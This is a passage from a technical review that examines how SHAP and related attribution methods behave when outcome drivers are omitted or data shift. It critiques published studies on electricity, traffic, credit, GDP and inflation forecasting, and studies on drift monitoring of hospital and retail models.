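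Mhasawade and colleagues point out that the simulated groups were equally easy to predict, whereas in the Adult data the models were about 13 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. The omitted variables may also have been too weak to matter. Without nationality, the network's accuracy rose slightly, from 78.8% to 79.0% for men and from 91.3% to 91.9% for women. Leaving out gender did not reduce its accuracy either. Even if these variables affect income, the network did not need them to predict it, so the Adult results provide little evidence about the effect of omitting a strong driver.

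The study tested only LIME, and its causal graphs had no unmeasured confounding between group and outcome. It never compared the explanations with the true effects, so even a large fidelity gap would not show how far apart they are.

### How strong real omissions are

The size of the error in a simulation depends on numbers that its creators chose. Dillon and colleagues designed their example to show how a causal reading can fail. One example is enough to prove that this can happen, but it cannot show how often a missing driver reverses a sign in practice.

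Using the same approximation as before, SHAP would give discounts the wrong sign whenever the coefficient on need was above about 0.008. Dillon and colleagues set it to 0.18 in the code, so even a twentieth of that strength would reverse the sign. This happens so easily because the true effect of discounts is tiny. If the coefficient on discounts were above about 1.2 instead of 0.05, SHAP would give the right sign but still understate the effect. The danger therefore depends on how strong the hidden driver is compared with the effect one wants to measure, and on how closely the hidden driver is correlated with the feature that has that effect.

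Mhasawade and colleagues varied the direct effect of the omitted variable from 0 to 1.5, but a simulation cannot establish which of these values is realistic for a hospital's records or a bank's. Wang and colleagues covered 81 kinds of data set, and Cickovic and Serafino ran 500 repetitions, but neither study left out a driver.

One can get closer to an answer by hiding a recorded variable in real data and comparing the results with and without it. In the two cases so far, leaving out nationality did not reduce the network's accuracy on the Adult data, while leaving out ability scores changed the credit for education by more than half in the wage records that Sun and colleagues used. Such tests are limited to variables that someone thought to measure and could. Customers' need for a product is hard to measure, so it would also be missing from a real company's data. To find out how much it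 distorts the apparent effect of discounts, the company would have to measure it or, as Dillon and colleagues recommend for such cases, run an experiment that gives out discounts at random.

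## Forecasting records in which new factors appeared

Within weeks, the COVID-19 pandemic changed how people travelled, worked and used electricity. Forecasts from those years show how attributions behave when a new factor affects a real outcome, although the true effects are unknown, unlike in a simulation. The possible explanations for a change in the attributions depend on whether the inputs included information about the new factor and whether the analysts kept one model or trained new ones.

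| Outcome | Inputs about the new factor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Daily electricity demand in New England | eight series on COVID-19 cases and deaths | one frozen model |
| Daily traffic congestion in Alameda County, California | new cases, deaths, hospitalisations and vaccinations | a separate model for each of three periods |
| Loan defaults from 2015 to 2024, apparently constructed data | employment status, during a simulated recession | retrained every year |
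| Quarterly growth of China's GDP | none | retrained as new data arrived |

### A frozen model of electricity demand

In *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England*, Ghanavati and Mosallaei (2026) forecast daily demand in six states from 118 inputs. Most describe the weather in six cities. The others include the calendar, demand 1, 7, 14 and 30 days earlier, and eight series on the pandemic. Their most accurate model, CatBoost, combines many decision trees. They trained it on 770 days between February 2020 and March 2022 and tested it without retraining on 165 days from August 2022 to February 2023.

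For each pandemic input, they compared the average size of its SHAP values, in megawatt-hours (MWh), and its rank among all 118 inputs in the two periods.

| Input | Training rank | Test rank | Training SHAP | Test SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 38 | 38 | 449 | 380 |
| Daily growth in deaths | 48 | 26 | 325 | 501 |
| Daily growth in cases | 50 | 36 | 304 | 425 |
| Deaths, 14-day average | 55 | 65 | 262 | 151 |
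| Cases, 7-day average | 64 | 76 | 137 | 95 |
| Cases, 14-day average | 67 | 97 | 131 | 30 |
| Deaths, 7-day average | 73 | 59 | 117 | 178 |
| Cases | 78 | 80 | 101 | 75 |

Three of the eight inputs rank higher in the test period. The model is frozen, so it responds to any given set of inputs as it did before, and its reliance on an input cannot grow. Unless the background data changed too, the different attributions must come from different input values. Ghanavati and Mosallaei instead interpret the higher ranks as a sign that the model relied increasingly on stale pandemic signals after people had stopped changing their behaviour in response to them.

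The total also shows no sign of growing reliance, since the eight averages add up to 1,827 MWh in the training period and 1,835 MWh in the test period. Credit shifted toward the two growth rates, whose total rose from 629 to 926 MWh, while the total for the other six inputs fell from 1,198 to 909 MWh.

One possible reason is that percentage growth swings more when counts are low. A rise from 2 deaths to 6 is 200% growth, while a rise from 102 to 106 is about 4%. Low or irregularly reported counts in late 2022 would therefore give the model more extreme growth rates and could produce larger attributions. Ghanavati and Mosallaei don't report how the growth rates were distributed, but plotting them for both periods would test this explanation.

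An input's rank also depends on the attributions of the other inputs. Deaths stayed in 38th place although their average attribution fell by 15%. Growth in cases gained 14 places, but its test value of 425 MWh would have ranked 39th at best in the training period, behind deaths at 449 MWh. At least three of those places therefore come from smaller attributions for other inputs. The season may also contribute, since the training data cover about two years and the test data cover only late summer to winter. Comparing the same months would remove that difference.

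Ghanavati and Mosallaei may still be right that the old relation between the pandemic and electricity demand no longer held, which would be concept shift. But a frozen model's attributions don't depend on outcomes, so the table would look the same whether or not the shift had happened, and the evidence has to come from the forecast errors.

### Important inputs and accurate forecasts

Ghanavati and Mosallaei retrained four models without the pandemic inputs to see whether those inputs had become harmful. Two of the models were hybrids, which also receive features computed by a Transformer neural network. Test error fell in three of the four models. The study also includes versions without past demand, so readers can calculate the effect of removing the pandemic inputs from those versions too.

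| Model | Change in test error without pandemic inputs | Same change when past demand is also left out |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −1.7% | −5.9% |
| XGBoost | −0.8% | +2.5% |
| Hybrid with XGBoost | +3.2% | −1.5% |
| Hybrid with CatBoost | −1.4% | +2.4% |

A negative number means the model forecasts better without the pandemic inputs. For every model except plain CatBoost, the sign depends on whether past demand is available. Most of the changes are small compared with the variation between training runs. XGBoost had an error of 9,066 MWh in the main comparison and 9,507 MWh when Ghanavati and Mosallaei trained it again with the same settings. The 441 MWh difference is about six times the 72 MWh reduction in error from removing the pandemic inputs.

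Even for CatBoost, the result depends on the measure. Without the pandemic inputs, its root mean squared error fell, but its average percentage error rose slightly, from 1.87% to 1.90%. Training error fell by 17% for CatBoost and rose by 73% for XGBoost, and Ghanavati and Mosallaei read both changes as signs of harm. It is safer to conclude that the pandemic inputs made little difference to test-period accuracy, although the model's output still responded to them.

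Past demand mattered much more. Removing it raised the error of all four models by 8% to 36%. Yesterday's demand already reflects the pandemic's effect on demand, just as yesterday's sales at the kiosk already reflected the effect of its new rival. This may be why the models worked without case numbers.

A more direct way to check whether attributions match outcomes is the Shapley regression. Buckmann and Joseph (2022), in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow with an Application to Economic Forecasting*, include it as the last of three steps for central banks and other policy institutions. Analysts first compare the accuracy of several models, then divide the forecasts among the inputs, and finally test which inputs' contributions are statistically significant. For this test, they regress the actual outcomes on the Shapley values:

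$$y=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_k\phi_k+\text{error}.$$

A coefficient near 1 means the outcome moves as much as the attributions imply, while one near 0 means the input moves the forecast without helping to predict the outcome.

In the linear example from the theory sections, the model trained without $Z$ has a slope of 3.5. While the correlation between $X$ and $Z$ stays at 0.5, the coefficient on the SHAP value of $X$ is 1. If the correlation falls to 0, the best slope becomes 2 and the coefficient falls to 2/3.5, or about 0.57. The regression would then show that the frozen model gives $X$ too much weight. It would not have detected the omitted driver before the correlation fell, because the coefficient was still 1. An independent new factor would also leave the coefficient unchanged and only increase the errors.

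Buckmann and Joseph applied their steps to forecasts of US unemployment one year ahead. Boosted trees and neural networks were more accurate than linear models, which they link to flexible models being able to capture relations that are nonlinear or vary over time. They found that a small set of inputs chosen by experts best balanced accuracy and interpretability, although a shorter list also leaves out more drivers.

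### A separate model for each period

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Traffic Congestion Prediction*, Zhu, Ng and colleagues (2026) divided the data at the start of the lockdown on 17 March 2020 and at the first major reopening on 19 June 2020. They predicted a daily index that compares actual travel times with those at 60 miles per hour. For each period, they selected inputs from the same 14 candidates and trained new models on the first 80% of the days.

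The selection kept nine inputs before the lockdown, six during it and eleven afterwards. New cases first appeared among the inputs during the lockdown, and new hospitalisations first appeared after it. Zhu and colleagues then computed SHAP values for a support vector regression, a model that can fit curved relationships. The most important inputs before the lockdown were weekend, day of the week, dew point and holiday. After the lockdown, they were weekend, day of the week, fuel price and new hospitalisations.

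Zhu and colleagues describe fuel price and COVID-19 hospitalisations as newly significant. Fuel price was already an input to the first model, so only its importance was new. Hospitalisations could hardly have mattered before the lockdown, because the first period contains few days on which there were any. Both factors could appear in the explanation for the third period only because they were on the list of candidates. Remote work, which Zhu and colleagues mention as a possible reason why traffic did not fully recover, was not a candidate, so it could not appear in any of the explanations.

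Fuel price looks like a proxy for an omitted driver. Higher prices went with more congestion, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that people avoided public transport and drove despite the cost, though they caution that testing this would require data on how people travelled. Alternatively, prices and traffic may both have risen as the economy reopened. The index climbed gradually during the third period, and fuel prices rose by about 30% in the data. No input measured how far restrictions had eased, so the effect of reopening could have been attributed to fuel price. If so, the attribution gives no reason to expect that more expensive fuel would leave traffic unchanged or increase it.

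The largest change in the record is the sudden drop in congestion when the lockdown began, which falls at the boundary between the periods covered by two separate models. If the background data come from the same period as the model, SHAP explains how one lockdown day differs from the average lockdown day. The lockdown itself is part of that average, so it receives no attribution. With a single model of all three periods and an input for the severity of restrictions, SHAP could have attributed some of the drop to the lockdown.

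The importance of new cases during the lockdown also rests on little data, since that period has 94 days, of which about 75 were available for training. Zhu and colleagues also found strong negative attributions for new cases when they applied Integrated Gradients to a neural network, using three baselines. This agreement makes it less likely that the choice of baseline produced the result. However, the maps they present explain one date per period, and the date for the third period is New Year's Day 2021, when traffic is unusual anyway.

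Zhu and colleagues also removed one important input from each period and retrained the models. They report substantially worse forecasts, including in the third period, where the input they removed was new hospitalisations. This is good evidence that hospitalisations helped to predict congestion, but it does not show whether people stayed at home because of the hospital figures or because of news and official advice that changed at the same time.

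### Yearly retraining and structural change

Analysts sometimes treat a change in explanations as a sign of structural change, meaning that the outcome now depends on its drivers differently. John (2025) comes close to this view in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*. For each year, John trains a loan default model on all previous years, explains it with SHAP on that year's applicants, and compares the inputs' importance from year to year.

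The data, which cover 2015 to 2024, appear to be synthetic, because John names no lender, refers to "simulated recessionary conditions" and recommends a later test on real banking data. If so, John could have compared the explanations with the rule that generated the defaults, but he reports only how similar the explanations are to each other.

| Measure of similarity between years | Range | Meaning of the lowest value |
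|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of importances | 0.991 to 0.998 | the proportions between importances barely changed |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.758 to 0.912 | about 12% of all pairs of inputs swapped order |
| Overlap of the ten most important inputs | 0.818 to 1.0 | one of the ten inputs was replaced |

John concludes that the rankings fluctuated enough to make the explanations unstable, but the reported changes are modest. Cosine similarity depends mainly on the largest importances, so it can miss changes in smaller ones. In 2024, the largest were 0.055 for loan amount, 0.034 for debt-to-income ratio and 0.023 for credit score. If the importance of credit score fell by a third and the other two stayed the same, the cosine similarity of the three would still be 0.994. Rank correlation gives too much weight to unimportant inputs, because a swap between two of them counts as much as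 a swap between the top two.

The training method also makes the explanations more alike. The 2024 model was trained on loans from 2015 to 2023 and the 2023 model on loans from 2015 to 2022, so if each year had the same number of loans, eight-ninths of the 2024 model's training data was also used to train the 2023 model. A sudden change in what causes default would at first affect only a small part of the training data.

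According to John, income and employment status became more influential during the downturn, and the reordering shows drift in the model's reasoning as well as in the inputs. But the inputs alone could make employment status more important. In the data, unemployment rises from roughly 5% to over 15% in the recession. Suppose that being unemployed always adds the same amount $b$ to the predicted risk, and that the background data come from the same year as the applicants. If a share $p$ of them is unemployed, the average size of the attribution is

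$$2p(1-p)\,b.$$

This is $0.095b$ at 5% unemployment and $0.255b$ at 15%, so employment status becomes 2.7 times as important without any change in its effect. With the background fixed at 5% unemployment, its importance still nearly doubles, to $0.185b$.

One could separate these possibilities by explaining both models' predictions for the same applicants, using the same background data. Any remaining difference would have to come from the models. Training several models on random samples from the same years would show how much of that difference is due to chance. This matters here because the models ranked risky borrowers only moderately well, scoring 0.63 to 0.66 where guessing would score 0.5.

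Even a difference that passes both checks could come from a changed correlation with an omitted driver. Attributions can also stay the same when an independent factor emerges, as in the linear example. A change in attributions is a good reason to look for structural change, but it doesn't establish that any has occurred.

John tried three ways of making the explanations more stable. Replacing old background data with data from recent applicants helped most consistently. But stability alone is a poor goal, because a chart that never changed would score perfectly even if the causes of default had changed completely.

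### A pandemic missing from the inputs

The forecasts of China's growth had no input about the epidemic. Yang, Xu and colleagues (*Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting*, 2024) used about 20 economic series, such as industrial output, retail sales, freight traffic and the GDP of other countries. For each quarter, they trained their models on the data available up to then and used current monthly figures to estimate GDP growth. In the first quarter of 2020, growth fell to −6.9% from 5.8% the quarter before.

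Yang and colleagues report Shapley values for seven machine-learning models in two crises. The pandemic closed factories and shops, which reduced industrial output and retail sales, so the models received information about it through these inputs. The table gives the median Shapley values across the models.

| Input | Financial crisis, 2008–2010 | Pandemic, 2020–2022 | Models in which it rose |
|---|---|---|---|
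| Industrial output | 0.79 | 1.05 | 5 of 7 |
| Retail sales | 0.51 | 0.93 | 5 of 7 |
| Steel output | 0.43 | 0.40 | 3 of 7 |
| Freight traffic | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2 of 7 |

Yang and colleagues single out freight as the input that became more important in the pandemic, which they attribute to disruption in the transport of goods. Their values show this increase in the two XGBoost models, but freight lost importance in the other five. The increases for retail sales and industrial output are larger and more widespread. They make sense if the pandemic reduced growth by closing shops and factories, but a reader who didn't know about the pandemic would see only that these two series mattered more. As in the lending data, some of the increase may also come from larger swings in the inputs.

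The forecasts were much worse in 2020–2022 than in 2014–2019. The root mean squared error rose from 0.22 to 2.16 percentage points for the average of the machine-learning models, and from 0.17 to 0.51 for the average expert forecast. Yang and colleagues think the experts did better because they had more up-to-date information and understood the shock. They recommend adding data on public health, traffic and news.

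Missing information explains only part of the gap. Most of the models are built from decision trees, which predict averages of past outcomes, so a random forest cannot forecast a value lower than any in its training data. Kernel ridge regression doesn't have this limit. Yang and colleagues applied it to a few factors that summarise the economic series, and its error in the pandemic was 0.92, less than half the error of the machine-learning average. The recorded data therefore contained much of the information about the collapse, but the tree models couldn't forecast a low enough value. Kernel ridge regression was not better in general, since its error in the financial crisis was 1.61, compared with 0.36 for the median machine-learning forecast.

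The Shapley values divide up the forecast, not its error, so they would not show whether the forecast missed because an input was missing or because of the model's form.

### Weights on past observations

A forecast can also be divided among past periods. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2025), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, write it as a weighted sum of the outcomes $y_t$ in the training data:

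$$\hat y=\sum_t w_t\,y_t.$$

For ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, the weights follow directly from the usual formula:

$$w^\top=x^\top\bigl(X^\top X+\lambda I\bigr)^{-1}X^\top.$$

Here $x$ contains the current inputs, each row of $X$ contains the inputs of one past period, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A past period receives a large positive weight if its inputs resemble the current ones, and a negative weight if they point in the opposite direction.

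Suppose a model predicts inflation from the change in oil prices alone, with both measured relative to their averages and no penalty. Oil prices have now risen by 2.

| Past period | Oil price change | Inflation | Weight | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

The contributions add up to a forecast of 6. Ordinary regression also gives 6, by multiplying a slope of 3 by an oil price change of 2. SHAP would attribute the whole forecast to oil prices, while the weights show that most of it comes from period C. Period A also raises the forecast, because the model treats it as the opposite of the present.

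Goulet Coulombe and colleagues extend this to other models. For a neural network with a linear last layer, they treat the outputs of the layer before it as the inputs to a ridge regression. For models made of decision trees, they use existing algorithms to recover the weights. The approach suits macroeconomics because a model may have 150 correlated inputs but few past observations, and economists can connect the date of each observation to known events.

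Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used it to examine forecasts of US inflation. After the collapse in the second quarter of 2020, every model forecast too little inflation for the third quarter, and some forecast −5% when the actual figure was 4.5%. The models gave a very large weight to the end of 2008, when oil prices also fell sharply. Some also treated early 2020 as the opposite of the late 1970s, as in period A of the example, and this lowered their forecasts further. When the researchers removed these comparisons, the forecasts came much closer to the actual figure.

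In early 2021, the models based their inflation forecasts on different past periods. Ridge regression, boosted trees and a standard neural network relied on the years before the pandemic and forecast inflation just above 2%. Kernel ridge regression gave more weight to 1974–1986. A neural network loosely structured on economic theory did not clearly favor any period in the first quarter, but by the second quarter it gave much of its weight to both inflation surges of the 1970s. For the 2022 peak, all the models gave high weights to the 1970s.

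Readers can use a date to recall information that the inputs lack. An economist who sees a large weight on late 2008 in a 2020 forecast knows that the 2008 crisis began in the banks and the 2020 crisis began with a virus, even if no input records either fact. She can therefore discount the comparison, which a chart of 150 attributions would not help her do.

The weights depend only on recorded inputs and past data, so the model treats two periods as alike if their recorded inputs are alike, even if unrecorded drivers differed. Because the contributions always add up to the forecast, the forecast for a period without real precedent is built from whichever past periods seem closest. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest measuring how concentrated the weights are. High concentration can be a warning that a forecast depends on one or two episodes, but it could also mean that the model has found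 a very good match.

They argue that by mid-2021, the weights gave an analyst quantitative grounds to expect high inflation. But other models pointed to the calm years before the pandemic, and the weights alone could not show which comparison would hold. A similar comparison failed in 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly. A neural network and a random forest gave heavy weight to earlier periods of rising rates and forecast a significant contraction that did not happen.

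## Deployed models: attributions used to detect and explain failure

When a deployed model begins to fail, someone has to notice the change, locate it in the data and find its cause. Attributions have helped with the first two steps. In the cases that researchers have described in detail, either people who knew the hospital identified the cause, or the researchers already knew it because they had planted the problem.

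### Two hospital models

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) discusses a model that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. In the model, having asthma lowered the predicted risk. The pattern was real, but it arose because patients with asthma received more intensive care, which was not an input.

Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma. It would kill 15% of those with asthma under ordinary care, but intensive care reduces this to 5%. A model trained with asthma but not level of care as an input learns a risk of 5% for asthmatic patients. Its predictions are accurate, and a negative attribution for asthma describes the model correctly. If the hospital then relied on the model to send asthmatic patients home, their risk would rise to at least 15% while the model still predicted 5%. Using the model would cause the concept shift. The negative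 attribution could warn of this danger, but only to someone with the medical knowledge to recognise it.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, looked for problems that arise after training, whereas care was missing from the pneumonia data from the start. They predicted how long patients would spend in the operating room, using 147,000 procedures from two hospitals and 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year of data and ran it on the next three years as a simulated deployment. They then used loss attribution to plot each feature's share of the error over time.

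| Feature | What the plot showed | Planted or found | Cause | Where the cause came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating room 6 | it began to increase the error two-thirds of the way through | planted | swapped labels for rooms 6 and 13 | the researchers |
| General anaesthesia | a short spike in error | found | a broken link in the records system left a field blank | a check with the hospital |
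| Atrial fibrillation | it reduced the error at first and increased it by the end | found | new equipment and staffing made a heart procedure shorter | the hospital and its heart laboratory |

The room swap was not visible in the model's overall error because procedures in those two rooms were a small fraction of the total. Monitoring how often each room appears would also have missed the swap if the hospital used both rooms equally often. Loss attribution revealed it because the room number no longer matched the durations.

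The atrial fibrillation feature marks patients who are having heart tissue destroyed to treat an irregular heartbeat. During the deployment period, the hospital began to use a balloon catheter that freezes the tissue, other catheters gained sensors that measure their contact with the heart wall, and specialised technologists shortened the preparation. The plot located the change in the right group of patients because all three developments affected the same procedure. It could not show that these developments had happened or how much each contributed, so Lundberg and colleagues went back to the hospital to find out. Their statistical test (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹) makes chance an implausible explanation for the trend but does not identify the cause.

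A feature's share turning negative is a late warning. If the model adds $b$ minutes for this procedure and the true difference is now $c$ minutes, then, other features aside, the share for these patients is $2bc-b^2$, as in the linear example. This is negative only when $c$ is less than half of $b$. If the model adds 60 minutes and the true difference falls from 60 to 40, the share drops from 3,600 to 1,200 but is still positive. At 25 minutes it is −600. A monitor should therefore watch for a decline in the share and not wait for the feature to become harmful.

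None of the three problems came from a new factor unrelated to the recorded features, such as a safety check that added ten minutes to every procedure. As in the linear example, such a factor would raise the model's error without giving analysts a feature to investigate.

### Comparing explanations before the outcomes are known

Loss attribution cannot be computed until outcomes are known. A hospital knows the length of an operation the same day, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Mougan and colleagues designed their "explanation shift" detector for cases where outcomes are delayed.

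The detector compares SHAP values from two periods. Analysts train the model, then compute SHAP values for new cases and for old cases that were not used in training. They label each set of SHAP values as old or new and train a second model, the detector, to predict the label. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random new case above a random old one. A score near 0.5 means the detector cannot distinguish the periods, and a higher score means the explanations have shifted. Mougan and colleagues use a linear detector, so its coefficients show which features' attributions differ most.

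They tested the detector on simulated data in which the outcome is the product of the first two inputs, plus the third. As they raised the correlation between the first two inputs, the detector responded more strongly than detectors trained on the raw inputs or on the model's outputs, and its coefficients correctly pointed to those two inputs. Part of the advantage over raw inputs may come from using linear detectors, because the higher correlation changes the average SHAP values but not the average inputs. A more flexible detector could also find the change in the raw inputs.

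The detector also does not respond to changes in inputs that the model does not use. When Mougan and colleagues shifted an irrelevant input by one standard deviation, a test on the inputs detected the shift, but the SHAP values did not change. This avoids pointless alarms, but it can also hide a factor that is starting to matter. Suppose the ice-cream kiosk from the first section had recorded the number of rivals nearby, and that number was one in every month of training. The model would have learned nothing from this input, so its attribution would stay at zero when two more rivals opened. A simple check of the inputs would detect the increase.

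In a test on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californians in the 2014 census survey to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They compared the model's explanations for that data with its explanations for 2018 data from every state and Puerto Rico. The explanations differed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. The survey has a separate citizenship code for people born in Puerto Rico and other US territories, so the comparison may have detected little more than this code. The result doesn't show how commuting differs in Puerto Rico or whether the model's predictions were worse there.

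Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy. It can also raise an alarm when accuracy has not fallen, as in their example of two inputs that swap ranges.

Cloud providers, including Amazon and Google, have sold monitors that compare a model's attributions on live data with those on its training data. A monitor that attributes only the model's output to the features also cannot detect concept shift, however often it runs.

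*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes concept shift as prevalent in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. In image data, covariate shift is more common because people label similar pictures the same way wherever they come from. The paper's experiments use 7,650 pairs of places from US census data, so they are better evidence about differences between places than about change over time. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists causes of concept shift including changes in the distributions of unrecorded confounders, in measurement error and in people's behaviour. A monitor that tracks only a tabular model's inputs and outputs may therefore miss a common type of failure, and missing drivers are one cause of it.

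### DriftGuard

Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa (2026), in *DriftGuard*, propose a system that detects drift in sales forecasts, diagnoses it with SHAP and retrains the affected models. For the diagnosis, they average each feature's SHAP values before and after the drift and take the difference:

$$\Delta\phi_i=\bar\phi_i^{\text{(drift)}}-\bar\phi_i^{\text{(baseline)}}.$$

They interpret a large positive difference as a sign that the feature is driving the increase in error. But their SHAP formula divides the model's output, a sales forecast, among the features. A positive difference therefore means that the feature now raises the forecast more than before, which can make the error larger or smaller.

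The kiosk's forecast of 50 plus half of yesterday's sales, which averaged 100 during training, illustrates the problem.

| Sales after the change | Forecast | Change in attribution to yesterday's sales | Error with this input | Error if the input stays at its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 110 | +10 | 10 | 20 |
| 80 | 90 | −10 | 10 | 20 |

In both rows, using yesterday's sales as an input halves the error that the change would otherwise cause. DriftGuard's rule would identify this input as a cause of the error in the first row but not in the second. Dividing the error among the inputs, instead of the forecast, as Lundberg and colleagues did, would show that yesterday's sales help in both rows.

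Alam and colleagues tested the system on daily sales of 30,490 product series in ten Walmart stores. They introduced five kinds of drift by altering the sales figures of a random 20% of products from day 1,800. For example, they cut sales by 20% to simulate a recession and tripled their variance to simulate a supply disruption. Four detectors monitored the forecast errors and inputs, and the system reported drift when at least three detected it.

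Alam and colleagues report detecting 97.8% of the planted drifts, after 4.2 days on average, with a false positive rate of 3.2%. Drift raised the forecast error from 4.8% to 19.2% of sales, and retraining lowered it to 5.7%. That 5.7% is hard to reconcile with the results by severity, where the error after retraining was 6.9% for mild drift and 9.8% for severe drift. They also report a return of up to 417 times the computing cost, but the figures in their main table, $3.7 million saved for $9,600 of computing, give about 384 times. The savings were calculated with a simplified model of inventory costs.

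These results do not test the diagnosis. SHAP plays no part in the detection, and the formula for choosing which models to retrain uses each product's loss of accuracy, so the system could achieve the same scores even if its SHAP module were useless. Alam and colleagues state that changes in SHAP values can guide repairs better than error-based methods alone, but they report no comparison to support this.

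They could have run one, because they knew which changes they had introduced. In the regional lockdown scenario, they chose the affected region and could have counted how often the diagnosis identified it. In the new competitor scenario, they lowered only the sales figures, which changed the inputs for past sales and their averages but left the calendar and prices as they were. A correct diagnosis would have been that no recorded feature caused the decline. The rule cannot reliably return this answer because it searches for the cause among the recorded features.

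### Dividing a fall in accuracy among changes in the data

Other methods start from the loss of accuracy and trace it to the change in the data that produced it. Cai and colleagues separate covariate shift from concept shift. In their example, a model trained in West Virginia to predict whether people are employed is 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland. Marylanders may differ in age or education (covariate shift), or people of the same age and education may have different chances of being employed (concept shift).

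One can compare the relation between inputs and outcome only for kinds of people who are found in both states. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution that gives most weight to inputs common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of the inputs in the old and new data, the shared density is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

In one method, researchers train a classifier to guess which data set a case comes from and give more weight to cases it cannot confidently classify.

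Suppose that the old data consist half of A cases and half of B cases, and the new data half of B cases and half of C cases. The model is wrong for 10% of A cases and 20% of B cases in the old data, and for 30% of B cases and 50% of C cases in the new data. Its overall error rises from 15% to 40%. Only B cases are shared, so the increase of 25 points has these parts:

| Part of the increase | Calculation | Points |
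|---|---|---|
| More cases of a familiar but harder kind | 20 − 15 | 5 |
| Changed relation between inputs and outcome | 30 − 20 | 10 |
| Cases of a new kind | 40 − 30 | 10 |

Each part suggests a different repair. Analysts can give familiar but harder cases more weight in training, and they can collect examples of new kinds of cases. If the relation has changed, Cai and colleagues recommend collecting new outcomes or looking for additional inputs that would make the relation stable again. Looking for such inputs amounts to searching for the missing driver, and the method gives analysts a reason to start searching but does not indicate where to look.

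The last row of the table can also contain concept shift. The model may fail on C cases because they are new, or because a new factor affects them. Without old C cases, there is not enough data to distinguish these two causes.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides the fall in accuracy more finely. The analyst draws a causal graph of the variables, and each variable's distribution given its direct causes becomes a player in a Shapley calculation. A coalition is a set of these distributions, and its value is the change in performance that would occur if only they had changed. Zhang and colleagues estimate this value by reweighting the old data so that the chosen distributions resemble the new ones.

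They calculate the shares for a model with one input. Suppose the input $X$ has variance 1, the model is $2X$, and the true slope was 2. The average of $X$ moves from 0 to 1 and the true slope rises to 3, which increases the average squared error by 2. The shift in $X$ alone would add nothing to the error because the model was right for every $X$, but once the slope has changed, the shift adds 1. Its share is therefore 0.5, the average of 0 and 1, and the change in slope gets the other 1.5. A change in the inputs can thus be assigned part of an increase in error even though it would not have increased the error on its own.

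The method has an advantage over SHAP because its graph can include variables that the model does not use, while SHAP, as Zhang and colleagues point out, can assign blame only to the model's inputs. In the linear example from the theory sections, a model trained on $X$ alone has a slope of 3.5, and its error rises by 4.5 when the correlation between $X$ and $Z$ falls from 0.5 to 0. If an analyst has recorded $Z$ and drawn it in the graph as an effect of $X$, the method assigns all 4.5 to the changed relation between $X$ and $Z$. If nobody has recorded $Z$, the method assigns the same 4.5 to the relation between $X$ and $Y$. The method assumes that the graph is correct and that every variable in the system is observed. Zhang and colleagues leave relaxing the second assumption to future work.

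The attribution also depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. In their example, performance falls by the same amount whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$, but the fall is attributed to the distribution of $X$ in the first case and to that of $Y$ in the second. Observational data generally cannot determine which graph is right.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and applied in the South. They removed many older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift. The method attributed 29.5% of the drop in performance to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the drop by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the 250 available Southern patients or on both regions together. The method therefore identified the known shift well enough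 to guide a useful repair, but its attributions for the other 70% of the drop could not be checked because the true causes were unknown.

A second study, on detecting tumours in tissue images from five hospitals, attributed most of the loss of accuracy to covariate shift. The graph treats the whole image as a single variable, so the result shows that the images differ between hospitals but not how.

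### Changes in time series

New intensive care patients may differ from earlier ones in the trend or variability of their measurements rather than the average. Liu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Going Beyond Static*, summarise each series of measurements by properties such as its slope, short-term variability and number of sudden breaks. For each property, they estimate how much worse the model does on the new patients when all the other properties have the same distribution in both groups. They also calculate a score with every property matched. Any loss in performance that remains may come from information missing from the records, such as differences in living habits.

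This last score matters because every other score includes the same leftover. Suppose a frozen model adds two independent inputs, and a new factor unrelated to both increases its average squared error by 9. Holding the second input's distribution equal leaves an increase of 9, so the first input gets a score of 9. The second input and the leftover also get 9. An analyst who looked only at the input scores would conclude that each input accounts for the whole increase. Subtracting the leftover from each input's score would correct this.

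Liu and colleagues present four case studies with records of 23,100 patients. In one, the shift was again deliberate. They trained a mortality model mainly on patients under 65 and tested it on patients with an average age of 77. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 73.8%, and the method gave age the highest score. Rebalancing the training data by age improved accuracy, as did rebalancing by the two features with the next highest scores, which are correlated with age.

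In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model on each patient's last 24 hours of measurements and tested it on the first 24 hours. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 76.2%. The trend in a nurse's rating of how active the patient is had the highest attribution score. This rating often changed over the last day but was mostly flat on the first. Liu and colleagues suggest that staff may not record many of the early changes. If so, part of the shift is in how the hospital measures patients rather than in the patients themselves, and we cannot tell the two apart from a score for the recorded trend.

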